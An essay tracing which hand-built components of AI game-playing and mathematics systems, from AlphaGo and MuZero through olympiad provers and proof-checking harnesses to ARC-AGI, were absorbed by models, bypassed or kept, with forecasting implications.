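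Training the network to match the search's output is a form of distillation. The teacher is the network combined with search, and the student is the network alone. The student only has to copy the search's conclusion, whereas the students in the Sokoban experiments had to write out the whole search. The teacher also improves whenever the student does, because the next search uses the new network. Training therefore transfers the benefits of search to the network, but the search remains useful.

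### How much of the improvement came from removing human knowledge

After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0. It played on one machine with four TPUs. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the Lee Sedol version.

The network's design had also changed, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that human knowledge had been holding AlphaGo back. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same games, a residual network, which has shortcuts between its layers, added over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. These figures come from a separate experiment and can't simply be subtracted from the 1,446-point difference, but they suggest that better networks explain much of it.

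AlphaGo Master is a better comparison for AlphaGo Zero because it had the same network design and learning algorithm, but still used hand-made inputs and rollouts and started its training on human games. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, and AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89–11. The human parts were evidently unnecessary by then, but because DeepMind removed all three at once, the match can't show whether any one of them was making Master play worse.

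The rollouts are a good example of absorption. Removing them had lowered the earlier system's rating by 713 points, but two years later a program without them beat one that had them, because the network had become good enough at judging positions. The hand-made inputs were also absorbed. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders for itself, though surprisingly late in training, given that they are among the first things human players learn.

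AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without using human games. DeepMind also trained a copy of its network on human games, and that copy predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did. But AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Self-play gave it better examples, though it did not learn everything that can be learned from human games.

### The network with the search switched off

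DeepMind also entered AlphaGo Zero's network in the tournament without its search. It had an Elo rating of 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full program. Under the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program. That estimate is rough because the gap is inferred through opponents of intermediate strength, but the full program is clearly much stronger.

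The program that beat Fan Hui rates 3,144 on the same scale, so by the formula the bare network would win about three games in eight against it. Within two years, a network that looked no moves ahead was nearly as strong as a program that combined a network with value estimates, rollouts and search, running on 176 GPUs.

About two years after 2015, a network alone could play as well as that year's AlphaGo. The best program still used search, however, so a forecast that it would drop search would have been wrong. AlphaGo's full single-machine program was 1,373 points stronger than its policy network alone, and the gap in AlphaGo Zero was larger. Search therefore did not become less useful as the network improved, although the hardware and the networks had changed too much for an exact comparison.

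### AlphaZero and the symmetries of the board

AlphaGo Zero still contained facts about Go, including its symmetries. Chess lacks these symmetries because pawns move only forwards and castling differs on the two sides of the board. AlphaZero had to learn several games with one method, so its developers removed the symmetries. They described AlphaZero in December 2017 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), and a year later in a fuller paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

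In the later paper's matches, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess engine, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2 percent of its games against Elmo, a champion program for shogi, or Japanese chess. All three programs ran on 44 processor cores, and AlphaZero also used four TPUs. Stockfish could not have used TPUs, however, and AlphaZero still beat it with a tenth of its thinking time. Training used far more hardware than the matches, with 5,000 TPUs generating games, and took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

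In Go, AlphaZero won 61 percent of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Both had trained for 700,000 steps, but AlphaZero used twice as many positions per step. The match shows that a program can do without the symmetries, but the extra positions may have offset any disadvantage from dropping them.

AlphaZero also kept some knowledge of each game. It used the rules to simulate moves, received its input as a grid that matched the board, and had special inputs for castling and repeated positions. The developers trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well. The training method, however, had become general. A new game needed another expensive training run, but nobody had to write down strategy for it.

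### What MuZero's learned model replaces

AlphaZero's search relied on a program containing the rules to work out what the board would look like after each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced that program with a neural network. Their system, MuZero, has three learned functions:

- The representation function turns recent positions or screen images into a set of numbers called the hidden state.
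- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates which moves are promising and how the game will turn out.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies the dynamics function three times. In training, it applies the function to five successive moves from a recorded game. At each step, training moves MuZero's predictions closer to the search's recommended moves, the rewards and the game's result. The hidden state does not have to resemble a board, as long as the predictions are right.

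The learned model replaces three uses of the game's rules inside the search. It predicts what follows from a move, which AlphaZero computed from the exact rules. The search needs no list of legal moves at later positions, because the network soon learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games. The search also needs no signal that the game has ended, because it may continue past checkmate and the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

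MuZero learns enough about the rules to plan, but it still needs a real game to enforce them. The game supplies the current position or screen, the legal moves for the current turn, and the rewards or final result. Training requires a huge number of these games. People also decided how to present the information. For chess, the developers lengthened the history given to the network from 8 positions to 100 so that it could predict draws correctly.

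MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with the same 800 simulations per move. Each board game took 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training. Because the search barely changed, these results show absorption more clearly than the earlier steps did. Absorbing the rules had little practical value for board games, whose rules are easy to program. It was useful on 57 Atari video games, where the system had no usable rules to search with. MuZero outscored R2D2, the previous best method, on 42 of these games, but scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge.

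The Atari results also show that the value of search depends on the task. MuZero played well with a single simulation, which meant following the network's suggestions, and using more than about 100 simulations did not improve its play further. In Go, it kept getting stronger with searches up to 100 times longer than those in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model may explain the weaker effect on Atari. Search still helped during training on Ms. Pacman, where networks learned faster with more simulations and a version trained without search ended up much weaker.

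### Six components and their fates

| Component | AlphaGo (2015) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017) | MuZero (2019) | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes, 160,000 | No | No | No | Bypass: self-play supplies the examples |
| Hand-made input features | Yes, including ladders and captures | No, only stones and recent history | No, only what the rules require | No, only board history or screen images | Absorption |
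| Hand-made rollouts | Yes | No | No | No | Absorption by the network's judgment of positions |
| Board symmetries | Yes | Yes | No | None described | Absorption, with more training |
| Known rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only outside the search | Absorption within the search; the real game still enforces them |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Persistence |

The search was the only component kept in every version, and it became simpler when the rollouts were removed. The discarded components mostly contained knowledge about particular games. The search is a general way of turning extra computation into better moves, and in "The Bitter Lesson" Sutton expects methods of this kind to last.

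DeepMind could afford thousands of chips, so throughout the table "no longer needed" means no longer needed by a laboratory with that budget.

### KataGo and the price of leaving features out

Wu (2019) describes the Go program KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo learns by self-play and uses no human games, but Wu put some knowledge of Go back into its inputs. The network receives information about ladders, groups of stones close to capture, and areas certain to survive.

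Wu did this to save computation. KataGo trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with roughly a fiftieth of the computation, since ELF OpenGo had used about 74 GPU-years. By 2022 KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

The Go-specific inputs accounted for only a little of this. Wu removed one technique at a time in training runs of about two days and estimated how much more training each version needed to reach the same strength.

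| Technique removed | Specific to Go? | Extra training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the amount of search from move to move | No | 1.37 times |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then correcting for it | No | 1.25 times |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
| Also predicting the score and who will own each point | Yes | 1.65 times |
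| Go-specific inputs and two small rules about passing | Yes | 1.55 times |

The individual factors multiply to about 3.6 for the general techniques and about 2.6 for the Go-specific ones. The runs were short, and Wu suspected that several techniques would matter more in longer runs.

The ablation complicates the claim that AlphaGo Zero absorbed the hand-made inputs. The network can learn about ladders without help, but doing so takes computation. With a fixed computing budget, leaving the inputs out lowered playing strength by 161 Elo points, so Wu kept them. A component that one developer no longer needs can therefore still be useful to another.

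For a forecaster, 1.55 is a small number. If the computation available for training grew fourfold a year, the inputs would be equivalent to about four months of growth, and the two Go-specific techniques together to about eight. A result that depends on such help is only slightly ahead of what a purely general method could do with more computation. This conclusion wouldn't hold for a component without which the result would be impossible with any amount of computation. Wu's experiment can't identify such a component, because every version could still learn to play well.

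### Twenty years from Deep Blue to AlphaZero

The lag was much longer in chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, but it also used a hand-made function to evaluate positions. AlphaZero, which learned to evaluate positions through self-play, did not appear until December 2017.

The chess engines of those two decades had many hand-built parts. Silver and colleagues describe these parts in the 2016 version of Stockfish and report that Deep Blue had most of the same kinds. The evaluation added up weighted features such as piece values, king safety and pawn structure. The search used a method called alpha-beta, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move, and many other rules about which lines to cut short or extend. Engines also had a book of openings and a table of perfect play for positions with few pieces.

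People had tried to replace the evaluation with a learned one long before 2017. NeuroChess, a program from the 1990s, used a neural network with 175 hand-made inputs and won 13 percent of its games against the program GnuChess. Giraffe reached the level of an international master in 2015, and DeepChess reached that of a strong grandmaster soon afterwards. Neither could compete with the best hand-built engines, whose evaluations were much faster to compute and so allowed a deeper search.

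The twenty-year lag runs from Deep Blue's win over the human champion to a learned program's win over the best engine, which by 2017 was far stronger than any human. The lag would be slightly shorter if it ended with the first learned program as good as Deep Blue. Even so, someone who predicted in 1998 that learning would replace hand-made evaluation in chess would have waited nearly two decades to be proved right. In Go, learning replaced the human game records and hand-made features within about two years.

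The hand-built engines also kept improving during that time. If their built-in knowledge limited how well they could play, that limit was well above human level, and an observer in 2005 or 2010 could not have predicted from their progress when a learned program would overtake them. AlphaZero's success also depended on methods first developed for Go and on thousands of chips of a kind that did not exist in 1997.

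### Stockfish kept its search

After losing to AlphaZero, Stockfish changed only in part. In 2020, its developers announced a learned evaluation (in a post cited by *ChessQA*, 2025). It is a small neural network designed to update quickly after each move, so Stockfish could keep its fast alpha-beta search.

According to Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, the network that replaced Stockfish's hand-made evaluation was first trained on the judgments of an earlier Stockfish that used human chess knowledge. This distillation absorbed some of the value of the earlier human work into the network. AlphaZero did not use that work and started from random play.

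The engineered search, however, persisted. DeepMind had replaced alpha-beta in AlphaZero with the more general search from its Go programs, and AlphaZero's developers argued that the result cast doubt on the belief that alpha-beta was inherently better for chess. Yet in October 2025, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* still described Stockfish 17, which uses alpha-beta, as the strongest chess engine. A forecaster who had looked only at AlphaZero in 2018 would have judged alpha-beta obsolete, but it remained useful in Stockfish once it was combined with a better evaluation.

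### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without search. They used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, at 50 milliseconds per move. This produced about 15 billion evaluations and took the equivalent of 24 years on a single processor. They then trained transformers to predict the evaluations. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It still needs code to list the legal moves, but it doesn't examine the opponent's replies.

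The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on Lichess. A tournament among programs, where ratings are lower and on a different scale, allows a comparison with search.

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
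| Transformer trained on Stockfish's judgments | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the teacher) | – | 2,711 |

The no-search figures for AlphaZero and Leela come from their value networks, which did better than their policy networks. With search, both programs ran 400 simulations per move.

The transformer finished 412 points below its teacher, so Stockfish would score about 91 percent against it. Making the network larger helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and roughly doubling the size again added 40. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that closing the gap may take a better design or better training rather than more scale alone.

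The comparison is a little unfair to the transformer, which was given only the current position, while the other programs also had the game's history and could avoid draws by repetition more easily. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by developers of Leela, notes that the experiment was meant to distil a search algorithm into a network, not to make the strongest possible player. Without search, Leela's own value network, which learned from self-play, was 119 points stronger than the transformer.

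Leela's network alone also came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search. Similarly, in Go, AlphaGo Zero's network alone nearly matched the full AlphaGo program of two years earlier. But adding the same search still improved Leela's much better network by 440 points, compared with 478 for AlphaZero's value network. In both games, later networks learned to do alone roughly what earlier ones had needed search to do, but the strongest programs still used search.

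## Olympiad mathematics with and without formal languages

A program can enforce the rules of Go and chess, so a system can play against itself millions of times and always find out who won. Somebody has to read a proof in ordinary English to know whether it is right. A proof in the formal language Lean, however, is a kind of computer code, and a program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones. Google DeepMind used Lean to apply AlphaZero's learning method to mathematics, but its olympiad system a year later did not use Lean.

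The test in both years was the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for students under 20. Contestants have two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six new problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and they must prove their answers. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

### The 2024 system and its translators

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes a system made up of two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People translated the six problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof, a language model trained with AlphaZero's algorithm, searched for proofs in Lean and kept training during the contest on variations of the problems that it generated itself. AlphaGeometry 2, which pairs a language model with a symbolic engine that derives geometric facts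 by rule, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. Other problems took up to three days. The system solved four problems, but neither of the two in combinatorics, and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

A version of Google DeepMind's general model Gemini had already translated about a million problems into Lean for AlphaProof to train on. A mistranslated training problem does little harm, since it is still a formal statement to prove or disprove. In the contest, a mistranslation could lose all seven points for a problem, which may be why people translated those problems.

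The formal language also limited what the geometry system could attempt. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the first AlphaGeometry's language could express 66 percent of the IMO geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024. The developers extended it to cover 88 percent, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84 percent of all the problems. It therefore solved about 95 percent of those it could express, and even a perfect search would have added only four percentage points. Sutton's argument depends on human-built parts imposing limits of this kind. The developers could keep raising the limit, but only by adding more to the language themselves.

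It is also unclear how much the language model contributed to the geometry. Its job was to suggest auxiliary points, which are not in the problem but make a proof possible. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a program that solved 25 of 30 past olympiad problems by adding points at random, matching the first AlphaGeometry. With hand-written rules for choosing the points, the program solved 28. It also solved the 2024 contest's geometry problem in under 20 seconds. That problem accounted for seven points of the 28-point score that made news in 2024, so counting those seven as progress in language models probably gives the models too much credit.

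### Gold-level scores in July 2025

A year later, a version of Gemini did not need people to translate the problems into a formal language. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. It solved five of the six problems for 35 points, the minimum for gold that year. IMO coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria as the students' but did not examine the system.

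OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who described an experimental reasoning model that worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet. Wei added that the approach was not a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Three former IMO medallists graded the proofs, according to Scientific American, and OpenAI posted the proofs online. Both companies' systems failed only on the sixth problem.

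Neither company described its method fully, but Google DeepMind disclosed more. Its model used parallel thinking, exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them before answering. The developers trained it further with reinforcement learning on material that included "theorem-proving data". They also gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems and added general hints on IMO problems to its instructions. The collection and hints are a small custom harness that took far less work to build than a formal geometry language, but nobody outside the company can tell how many points they added.

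### Did the 2025 models absorb the formal system?

The 2025 models clearly bypassed translation rather than absorbing it. Nothing in the new systems required a formal statement, so the models did not learn to translate the problems for a solver.

The proof checker, Lean, is harder to classify. AlphaProof used it to check which attempts were right, and any system that solves olympiad problems must have some way to reject its own bad ideas. A model that writes five sound proofs in an exam has presumably learned to do some of this itself, which would be absorption. An ablation that gave the 2025 model the same problems with and without Lean could settle this, but neither company has published one.

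Google DeepMind had explained in 2024 why systems that don't use Lean might do better. People have written very little mathematics in formal languages, whereas methods based on ordinary language can draw on orders of magnitude more text. But models using ordinary language produced reasoning steps that looked plausible and were wrong. As models made fewer of these errors, checking proofs in Lean became less valuable, while the advantage in data remained.

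The formal work may still have contributed to the later model. The "theorem-proving data" could have included AlphaProof's output, in which case the 2025 model would be partly a distillation of the 2024 system. Luong and Lockhart don't say whether the data was Lean code or ordinary proofs. The staff lists are more informative. Google DeepMind named eight people as leaders of or key contributors to AlphaGeometry 2, and all eight are among the leading contributors to the 2025 effort. Lockhart, who helped coordinate that effort, had worked on AlphaProof. But the 2025 list includes none of AlphaProof's three leaders, and it does include two of the three people who led a separate experiment from 2024.

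That experiment was a system, also built on Gemini, that reasoned in ordinary language. The company tried it on the 2024 problems and called it promising. The 2025 model looks more like a successor to that system than to AlphaProof. People who had built formal systems could apply what they knew about hard problems and good proofs to the new model without using Lean.

Lean proofs may have helped Gemini, but OpenAI's result is the best evidence that the formal work wasn't necessary. Willison quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company declined to take part in a Lean version of the contest. OpenAI had been working on general reasoning in ordinary language instead, and it solved the same five problems as Google DeepMind in the same week.

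### A checking loop for publicly available models

Both gold-level models were unreleased. The models publicly available in 2025 did much worse on the same problems until two researchers added a harness.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built the harness almost entirely from prompts, without tools, web search or Lean. The model writes a solution, under instructions to put rigour ahead of reaching an answer, and then tries to improve it. The same model is then told to grade the solution strictly. It checks the proof step by step and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but lacks enough support. The grader may not repair anything. The solver uses the list to revise the proof, and the cycle repeats. The harness accepts a proof only if it passes five separate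 checks.

Five checks are much stricter than one. If the grader misses a particular serious error one time in ten and the checks are independent, a proof with that error would pass all five once in 100,000 attempts. But the same model does every check, so it may miss the same error each time. Repeated checks also reject more correct proofs. A grader that wrongly faults one correct proof in ten would reject 41 percent of them over five independent checks. The harness therefore has an optional step in which the model reviews the complaints and deletes mistaken ones.

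For a baseline, Huang and Yang used results from MathArena, a group that tests models on recent contests. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and choose the best for human grading. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6 percent of the marks, Grok-4 21.4 percent and GPT-5 38.1 percent, none of them enough for a bronze medal. With the loop, each of the three solved five problems out of six. (The paper gives this as about 85.7 percent, though five sixths is 83.3.)

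The comparison used different prompts and didn't hold computation equal, because Huang and Yang could run the whole procedure repeatedly until a solution passed. The result is more convincing because MathArena itself ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students, held after Huang and Yang had released their code. The model scored 57.7 percent alone, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 human participants, and 94.5 percent with the loop, which would have placed it third.

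Part of the gain came from giving the model more reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 for one prompt, and Huang and Yang saw it use nearly all of them on its first attempt. Asking it to improve the draft gave it another 32,768. The harness is no longer needed for this once a provider raises the limit, even if the model is no better at mathematics. Checking, however, is a skill that a later model would have to learn.

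### Training the loop into the model

By the middle of 2026, developers were training models to check and repair their own proofs. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 338,000 examples written by a stronger model. Some examples showed a solution, while others showed a critique of a solution or a repair that followed the critique. The researchers then used reinforcement learning. When the model failed a problem in more than half of its attempts, they turned the failures into new exercises in which the model had to find the faults in an earlier attempt and write a correct proof.

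The finished model, SU-01, reached bronze level on the 2025 IMO problems without a harness. Adding Huang and Yang's loop raised its score to 35 points. Training a model on the loop's behavior therefore did not make the loop unnecessary, at least for a model this small.

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. This single model was also trained to write, check and repair proofs. A harness keeps a population of candidate proofs, has the model criticise and repair them, and picks a winner by tournament. With the harness, the model scored 35 points on the 2025 IMO and 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. In a single attempt it scored 27 and 26, according to Engineer's Codex's *Generate, Critique, Repair*.

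| Model | Exam | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | IMO 2025 | About 9 points, best of 32 attempts | 5 of 6 problems |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | IMO 2025 | About 13 points, best of 32 attempts | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | IMO 2025 | 16 points, best of 32 attempts | 5 of 6 problems |
| SU-01 | IMO 2025 | Bronze level | 35 points |
| MiniMax-M3 | IMO 2025 | 27 points | 35 points |
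| MiniMax-M3 | USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 26 points | 36 points |

The harness added about 19 points to GPT-5's score and only 8 to the MiniMax model's, which suggests that later models had absorbed part of it. But no system scored above about 35 points on the 2025 exam, so the MiniMax model, starting from 27, had little room to gain. On the American exam, where the MiniMax model scored higher, the harness added 10 points. The 2025 problems had also been public for most of a year when these two models appeared. Li and colleagues filtered their training problems for overlap with the tests, but an exam that a model could not have seen would provide better evidence.

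Both projects also had to replace Lean in training, where it would have determined which of the model's proofs to reward. Li and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeekMath-V2, to grade each proof one or zero. Such a judge can be fooled, so the researchers first screened out malformed and repetitive answers. MiniMax's judge is designed to reject some good proofs so that fewer bad ones pass, because losing a good example does less harm than teaching the model to write convincing mistakes. AlphaProof used Lean both in training and during the exam, whereas these projects gave its training role to a model that imitates it imperfectly.

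### Perfect scores in 2026

AI systems scored 42 out of 42 for the first time at the 2026 IMO, held in Shanghai in July. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited the first perfect score to dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. According to *Наздогнав людей* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the companies received the problems after the students had finished, and RedNote told reporters that the rules barred human help during the test.

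RedNote achieved its score with scaffolding, although the headlines credited the model. van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, points out that the company had put a branch of the model inside an internal harness, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. In August, RedNote released a different version of the model, without that harness. A forecaster who read only the July coverage would have wrongly recorded the score as one the model achieved without scaffolding.

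A native result followed within days, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which the model had no harness or tools and was told to write a rigorous, self-contained proof for each problem. It wrote four solutions to each of the six problems. A solution counted only if three language models all accepted it, and all 24 solutions met that standard. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each full marks.

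This test meets more of the conditions for showing absorption than anything from 2025. The exam was new, held two months after the model's training data ended in May. It is also clear that the minimum harness was one prompt and up to 256,000 tokens of output. One solution reached that limit, so Anthropic sampled it again at a lower effort setting. Two of the three judges were Anthropic's own models, but this is a minor concern because humans also graded the solutions.

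Opus 5's limit of 256,000 tokens is nearly eight times the reasoning budget that Gemini 2.5 Pro had in Huang and Yang's experiments, so Opus 5 could try an approach, find the fault and start again within one answer. Student models in the distillation experiments often failed to learn a search from its written record, but a model trained to reason at length can check its own work as it goes, without having to copy any particular search. Anthropic's test can't show how much of Opus 5's success came from better mathematics and how much from the higher token limit. A developer can now leave out Huang and Yang's loop and still get a perfect score on a new exam.

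Other tests suggest that Opus 5's result was not unusual. Deedy Das of the investment firm Menlo Ventures gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, and reported that each scored 42 points. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test of eight models inside the company's coding agent, with one instruction and a tool for submitting answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with published weights, scored 30 points for 12 cents. The gold threshold was 29, six points lower than in 2025, so the students seem to have found this exam harder. Two years earlier, a system with human translators, a proof checker and up to three days per problem had scored 28.

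### Lean returns in research mathematics

A few experts can grade six olympiad proofs in an afternoon, but AI produced far too much mathematics later in 2026 to be checked that way. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that OpenAI posted the manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project (2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, found that about 45 percent of the papers, some 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, so nobody has to read those proofs line by line to trust them.

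*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. It made progress on about 9 percent of them. These were research problems, and most took less visible human preparation than AlphaProof had needed for a school contest. Whether the results count as native depends on what happened after the prompt. An unreleased model can run many lines of reasoning in parallel on its developer's servers, and the user would see none of them.

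The most famous result of the year was written in Lean. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines of code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A version of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, followed five days after the release, and Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Most of the first version evidently wasn't needed for the argument. Someone writing a thousand lines a day would have needed more than 46 years to write it, but that length was practical because a machine wrote the code and another program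 checked it.

Lean's role in this work has changed since 2024. AlphaProof could only search for proofs in Lean, so people had to translate each problem first. A model that can reason in ordinary language doesn't need that translation, and uses Lean to make its finished argument checkable. It probably also runs the checker as it works, much as a coding agent runs tests and reads the error messages, because seventeen million lines that all pass would be hard to produce otherwise. If so, this is a case of relocation, since the proof checker has become a tool that the model runs itself.

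People were still involved in the Riemann proof. The mathematician Alpöge guided the approach until, in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So the result is not evidence that a model could have proved the hypothesis from a single prompt.

The other major result of the autumn depended on a much larger harness. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is roughly a century of agent time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and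 Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters for forecasting as well as for credit, because the result is weaker evidence of the models' ability if the agents started with a promising method instead of finding it themselves.

Stronger models thus made the harness unnecessary for olympiad problems and, within months, made it worth building a far bigger one for a harder problem. This history fits Liu's expectation that better models would lead to more ambitious harnesses. A single agent may well solve problems as hard as Navier–Stokes in a year or two, but by then laboratories will probably be running large teams of agents on something harder.

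### What happened to each function

| Function in the 2024 system | What performs it in 2026 | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| People translate the problem for the solver | Nothing; the model reads the official text | Bypass |
| A symbolic engine derives geometric facts | The general model | Absorption |
| A search tries out proof steps in Lean | Long reasoning by the model, sometimes with parallel attempts | Partly absorption, partly relocation to the provider's service |
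| The proof checker rejects wrong attempts during the exam | The model's own checking, with a loop around weaker models | Mostly absorption |
| The proof checker decides which proofs to reward in training | Language models acting as judges, in the projects that published their methods | Relocation |
| The proof checker guarantees the finished proof | Human graders at olympiads, Lean for much research | Persistence, on a much larger scale |

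The table compares systems from different companies, and most details of most of the 2026 models are secret, so these labels are judgments about functions rather than findings from ablations. The evidence is strongest for translation, since Opus 5 received the problems in plain English and solved them all. It is weakest for search, because a provider could run a search on its servers that outsiders can't see.

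Guaranteeing that a finished proof is correct matters more now because models produce arguments faster than mathematicians can read them. Better models don't remove this need. Even if a model were right 99 times out of 100, about seven of 722 manuscripts would be wrong, and readers would want to know which ones.

People also still have to judge whether a formal statement expresses the theorem they care about, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes that statement. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines, and thousands of mathematicians can read it. But a lemma in the 500th manuscript of a batch may have no such readers, and a mistake in how the model stated it could go unnoticed for years.

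## ARC-AGI scores with and without a harness

The olympiad is held only once a year, with new problems each time. The ARC-AGI puzzles allow a finer measurement because ARC Prize keeps sets of hidden puzzles and publishes dated scores on them, for models with and without a harness. The dates show roughly how many months passed before a model without a harness beat a harness's score.

### The three benchmarks

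Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule, such as colouring in every closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two attempts to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025*. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but needs more steps of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third benchmark.

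ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. On each level, the score is the number of actions a typical person needed divided by the number the model needed, squared. A model that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. A score of 30 percent therefore doesn't mean a model finished 30 percent of the games.

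Each benchmark has public and hidden puzzles. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set, whose puzzles are unpublished but pass through the companies' servers during testing. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 55 semi-private ones.

### How soon models alone beat the harnesses

Hand-built systems led on ARC-AGI-1 for years. The winning program in a 2020 competition searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20 percent of that contest's hidden puzzles. Four years later, GPT-4o scored only 5 percent by itself.

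Ryan Greenblatt scored 43.0 percent on 17 June 2024 with a harness in which a language model wrote and refined thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Such programs can be checked against the puzzle's own examples, since a program that can't turn the example inputs into the example outputs must be wrong. Six months later, on 20 December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, the first score above 43 percent without a harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

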